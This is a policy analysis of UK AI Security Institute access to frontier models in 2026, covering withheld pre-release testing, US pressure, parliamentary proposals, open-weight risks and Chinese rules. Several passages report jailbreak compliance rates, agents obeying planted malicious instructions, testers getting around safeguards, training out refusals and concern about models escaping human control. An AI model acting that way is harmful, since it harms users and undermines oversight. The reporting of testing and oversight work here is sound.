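At first this worked well. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. By September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

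In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, as Westminster Brief records. Engaging with a company may mean less than testing its model, and outsiders can't check which happened. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written question from January about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on this, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

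That is a fair reason for silence about a model nobody has announced, but a weaker one here, because the question was about models that were already public, and a list of cooperative companies would hardly help an attacker. Without such a list, nobody outside government knows whether AISI covers three developers or nine, and a company can refuse access without harming its reputation. Members of Parliament have also had trouble with AISI. Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to AISI's director in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a request to meet in July had gone unconfirmed until September.

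Press reports reveal more about September 2026 than the government has.

| Model | Release | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Around the start of September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 1 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 22 | Apparently not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | September 22 | Apparently not |

The government confirmed the first row in a statement to IT Pro, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The second row comes from the Financial Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations did get the model, and that no company had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, its version for the general public, on the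 same day. If Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do, the public could use a model whose full abilities AISI hadn't measured.

The last two rows are less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relies on a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the administration had applied it unevenly.

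So AISI's known coverage of these two companies fell from both to one, and then apparently to neither for a short time. The two refusals were also related. When every agreement is with a company in the same foreign country, that country's government can end them all with one request.

Washington reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. On December 1, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published new hacking tests of three OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into an imitation company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Cooperation with OpenAI has clearly survived, but a report published two weeks after a release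 doesn't show when the testers first got the model.

Analysts disagree about how long the arrangement will last. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, are less pessimistic but also think AISI can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on American goodwill, such as building testing tools, helping private British testers grow and researching ways to verify what AI companies claim.

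### What the Commons committee wants

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, published *Guardrails for growth* on November 18, 2026. The report praises AISI's work and lists ten gaps around it. Three matter most for coverage: the government has no statutory power to get access to a model, no independent body has to verify a company's safety claims, and no authority can restrict or halt a model's deployment. The other gaps include internal use before release, incident reporting, liability, whistleblowers and the irreversible release of weights.

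Each of the three powers is of limited use without the others. A tester with access but no power to stop a release can only advise. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ", and there may already have been such a case. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including one that could extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the model anyway. It isn't clear from the exchange how serious the weakness was or whether Anthropic had reduced it before the release. But if AISI and Anthropic did disagree, Anthropic's opinion alone determined whether the model was released.

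The committee makes recommendations on each gap and thinks Britain may need five approaches together:

1. Targeted laws and regulations against known risks.
2. A statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm.
3. Digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company infringes.
4. Criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm.
5. International cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

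The second is the most ambitious because a duty to prevent harm, unlike a duty to run certain tests, would also apply to dangers that no test covers. A court or regulator would have to decide how much prevention is enough, which again raises the unsolved problem of acceptable risk. The committee's list of gaps begins with the lack of definitions of acceptable harm.

Other parliamentarians want something similar. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in September for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain. The government has long preferred to regulate AI where people use it. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI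 Security Institute*, 2025). A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool, but it has no way to deal with a general model that helps somebody in another country attack a hospital.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on December 6. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports his argument that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated. He thought compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive, and that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having players with no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

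Losing access could mean that British customers lose the right to buy the best models, or that AISI loses the chance to test them early.

Whether customers would lose out depends partly on the size of the market. Britain accounts for a little over 3% of the world economy, and the EU for roughly five times as much. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue that earned 3% of it in Britain would have $1.5 billion in British revenue. A law that delayed each new model there by three weeks would cost the developer much less than leaving, because the old model would stay on sale. If a tenth of British revenue during those weeks depended on the new model, each delay would cost about $9 million, or $35 million a year with four releases. Even if only a fifth of the $1.5 billion were profit, leaving would cost $300 million a year, more than eight times as much as the delays.

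Companies do sometimes leave, though. When Canada required large platforms to pay for news in 2023, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta blocked news on its Canadian services. A company may also worry less about one country's rule than about 30 others copying it. But OpenAI did make changes to return to Italy, whose economy is smaller than Britain's. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT there, made some fairly cheap changes and returned within about a month.

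The EU's experience fits this pattern. Meta kept some models out of Europe, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice and are now answering the Commission's questions under threat of large fines. Britain would have less bargaining power than the EU, so it would risk losing access to models if it demanded something expensive that nobody else required. It could probably make modest demands safely, especially if they resembled what the companies already do for the EU.

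Reynolds has a better case on AISI's early access. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give it access because it is a regulator. AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, while the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. According to Constantin, British officials fear that a new regulator could make developers reluctant to give AISI access too.

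Yet AISI lost Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had no law that might have provoked the company, and the EU's agency didn't get the model either. The pressure in September came from Washington. If the White House tells a company not to share a model, whether Britain has a statute won't change the company's decision. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) shows how little warning allies may get, since the June export directive lasted less than three weeks. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026) reports that a Commons science committee had already concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology.

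A country could reduce the danger by keeping the tester and the regulator apart. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for a narrow law on frontier safety, with the technical details left to competent authorities, while AISI stays a trusted technical body without regulatory powers. A developer might still suspect that whatever it shows AISI will reach the regulator. The law could limit this by specifying what AISI must pass on, such as evidence of an imminent severe danger, and protecting the rest.

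Parliament could also make testing a condition of sale in Britain instead of requiring developers to hand over unreleased models. A developer could then release its model elsewhere first, and could choose between AISI and another approved tester. British users might get a new model three weeks late. This would hardly matter to most of them, but people defending computer networks would lose part of the four to seven months before open-weight models catch up, so the law might let approved defenders use the model while testing continues.

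Reynolds is right that no national law can stop an attacker abroad from using an untested model against Britain. But every law against an imported danger has the same limit, and it doesn't show that Britain should let companies sell untested models to its hospitals and banks.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, because users have their own copies. A trillion parameters stored at four bits each take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive and takes little more than an hour to download on a fast connection. If 10,000 people have copied the file and 99% of them delete it when asked, 100 people still have it, and any of them can share it with everyone else.

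The Commons committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have no publicly disclosed agreement with AISI. Amazon's Ergo and Mistral's Large 4 raise the same problem, since copies are just as hard to recall when the developer isn't Chinese.

Some points of control remain after a release.

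| Point of control | What a government can limit | How people can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that host weights | Easy downloads from well-known sites | Use foreign sites or file-sharing networks |
| App stores | The developer's own phone app | Use the website or another company's app |
| Public procurement | Use by ministries, councils and public hospitals | Private users aren't affected |
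| Rented computing | Heavy use of the largest models | Rent abroad, buy machines or run a smaller model |
| Chips | Training of future models | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad or train more efficiently |

Governments have already taken measures against DeepSeek. In early 2025, its app disappeared from Italian app stores during a dispute over personal data, and Australia banned its products from government devices. Both measures protected people's data from the company, but neither restricted the model's weights, which people in Italy and Australia could still download and run without sending DeepSeek anything.

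Governments can control misuse better through rented computing, because the largest models don't run on a home computer. A 500-gigabyte model needs about eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per chip, the price used earlier, that costs $16 an hour, or about $400 a day. A criminal can afford that but usually has to rent the machines, and a government can require rental companies to check who their customers are and act on signs of an attack. British rules would bind only companies that operate in Britain, so this works much better if the main cloud-computing countries agree to similar rules. It would not stop people from misusing smaller models on their own computers.

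Chip controls work earlier in the process. Since November 19, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. A longer gap would give defenders more time, but it would do nothing about models already in circulation, and Britain has little control of its own over the chip supply.

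The developer could also make the weights less dangerous before releasing them, by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Users can't easily get a model to reveal what it never learned. In October UK AISI tested this on open-weight models that work with proteins and found the filtering effective and selective, but its effects may not last if someone trains the model further. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it. The developer has to do the filtering itself, and only its own government can readily require it to.

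### Testing without the developer's consent

Anyone can test an open-weight model, which removes the access problem AISI had with Mythos 5.1. But testers still lack the training data and the company's internal findings, and they cannot begin until the weights are public.

CAISI published the first large government evaluation of this kind on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

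| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Complying with openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% for R1-0528, 8% for the American models |
| Agents obeying malicious instructions planted in their task | 12 times as likely with DeepSeek's most secure model as with the American frontier models |
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
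| Cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks | 35% lower on average for one American model than for DeepSeek's best |

The 94% figure matters mainly to a business that builds a chatbot on the weights without adding its own filters. A determined attacker could train the refusals out of R1-0528 anyway, or out of gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. For severe misuse, the capability results matter more, and they showed DeepSeek behind.

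CAISI had a kind of conflict of interest, because it belongs to a department that promotes American exports, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. But others can download the same weights and check the results, which is harder to do for CAISI's unpublished tests of American models.

CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in late 2025, though still behind the leading American models. The newest published government test of a Kimi model appears to be a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI in July 2026, which found that K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. That assessment did not cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is now Moonshot's leading model.

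Defenders can at least learn what attackers now have by testing weights after release, but testing closed models gives them earlier warning. If open-weight models keep matching closed ones after four to seven months, the hacking capabilities Mythos 5.1 had in September 2026 will be freely available between January and April 2027. If AISI had tested the model in August, it could have told British hospitals and water companies what to prepare for. That warning may be the most useful thing early access provides, and Britain lost it for Mythos 5.1 even though few people there could use the model.

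### China's own rules

China's rules matter even to people who will never use a service based there, because only Beijing can order a Chinese developer not to release a model. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to keep illegal content out of their services' answers. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

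A Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025 adds more detail, including the kind of fixed pass mark that American and British law lack. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of questions from another set of at least 500 harmless ones.

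However, the pass mark mostly covers the wrong risks for a foreign government. Many of the 31 risks are political or social, such as content that undermines the state, discriminates or infringes someone's rights. A model could pass while being very good at hacking. The interim measures also don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, and the filters that help a service pass in China aren't part of the model's weights, so a copy run abroad may lack them.

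China may yet require safety checks before its developers publish model weights. On November 3 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards cover the decision to publish weights, they could provide a check before release that no foreign government can impose. In the same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay isn't binding, and China also gains influence abroad when other countries build on its free models. But if the government shares the essay's concern about losing control of AI, it has its own reason to test models for that risk.

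### Accepting each other's tests

If every country tests everything alone, they will duplicate a lot of work. By the earlier estimate, a thorough test of one release takes 48 person-weeks, so ten countries testing it separately would use 480. If one country does the test and another repeats a fifth of such tests as a check, the average is about 58 person-weeks per release.

Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has been able to rely on approvals from the United States, the EU, Japan and four other countries, while keeping the final decision. Some of the groundwork for a similar arrangement for AI exists. AISI coordinates the international network of testing institutes, which brings together ten countries, according to the minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Several of the institutes use AISI's testing software, Inspect, and AISI signed agreements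 with Germany and Australia in 2026.

Countries could accept each other's test results long before they accept each other's judgments about whether a model is safe enough. If an American test finds that a model helps with a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a British regulator can use that figure while setting its own limit at 0.5%. The regulator would need to see the test method, the exact model version and the safeguards that were running, and to know that British customers will get the same safeguards. If a company uses weaker filters in one country, or its filters work poorly in one language, those filters would need a new test, but the underlying model would not.

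The main obstacle at present is the difficulty of trusting the American results. CAISI tests more American developers by agreement than AISI is known to, and it sees their models first. But it has stopped publishing its research, so a British minister who relied on its results would be asking the public to trust a body they can't check. The two countries could start by exchanging full results in confidence and having AISI repeat a random sample of CAISI's tests. That might also suit the US government, which says it wants to see models first but doesn't necessarily object to Britain testing them afterwards.

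Sharing tests also makes flaws more likely to be missed. If a tester notices a particular flaw 70% of the time, one tester misses it 30% of the time, and two independent testers both miss it 9% of the time. Countries that accept one result lose the benefit of a second test, though that benefit is smaller if they would all have used the same software and questions. It makes sense to repeat the tests for the few most capable models and accept a single result for the rest.

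The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, is a looser form of cooperation. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

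The promise to allow testing adds little, because OpenAI and Anthropic already allow it and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide. The alerts could be more useful. In the summer, faulty test environments at one supplier affected three developers over several months, and a prompt warning from the first developer to notice might have spared the others. For the alerts to work, somebody has to define a serious incident and require companies to report one within days. The alerts should also go to companies that didn't sign.

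Those that didn't sign include Google, Meta, the United States and China. Ten of the eleven leading developers are based in those two countries, so France, home to Mistral, is the only signatory country with a leading developer. The signatories can pass laws for their own markets, share test results and warn each other, but none of them can stop an American or Chinese company from training a model or publishing its weights. In 2027 Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The Commons committee is already collecting evidence on whether Britain could use that year to secure a convention. Notice before the release of very capable weights would be a sensible first request, since it needs no agreement on acceptable risk and gives every country time to prepare.
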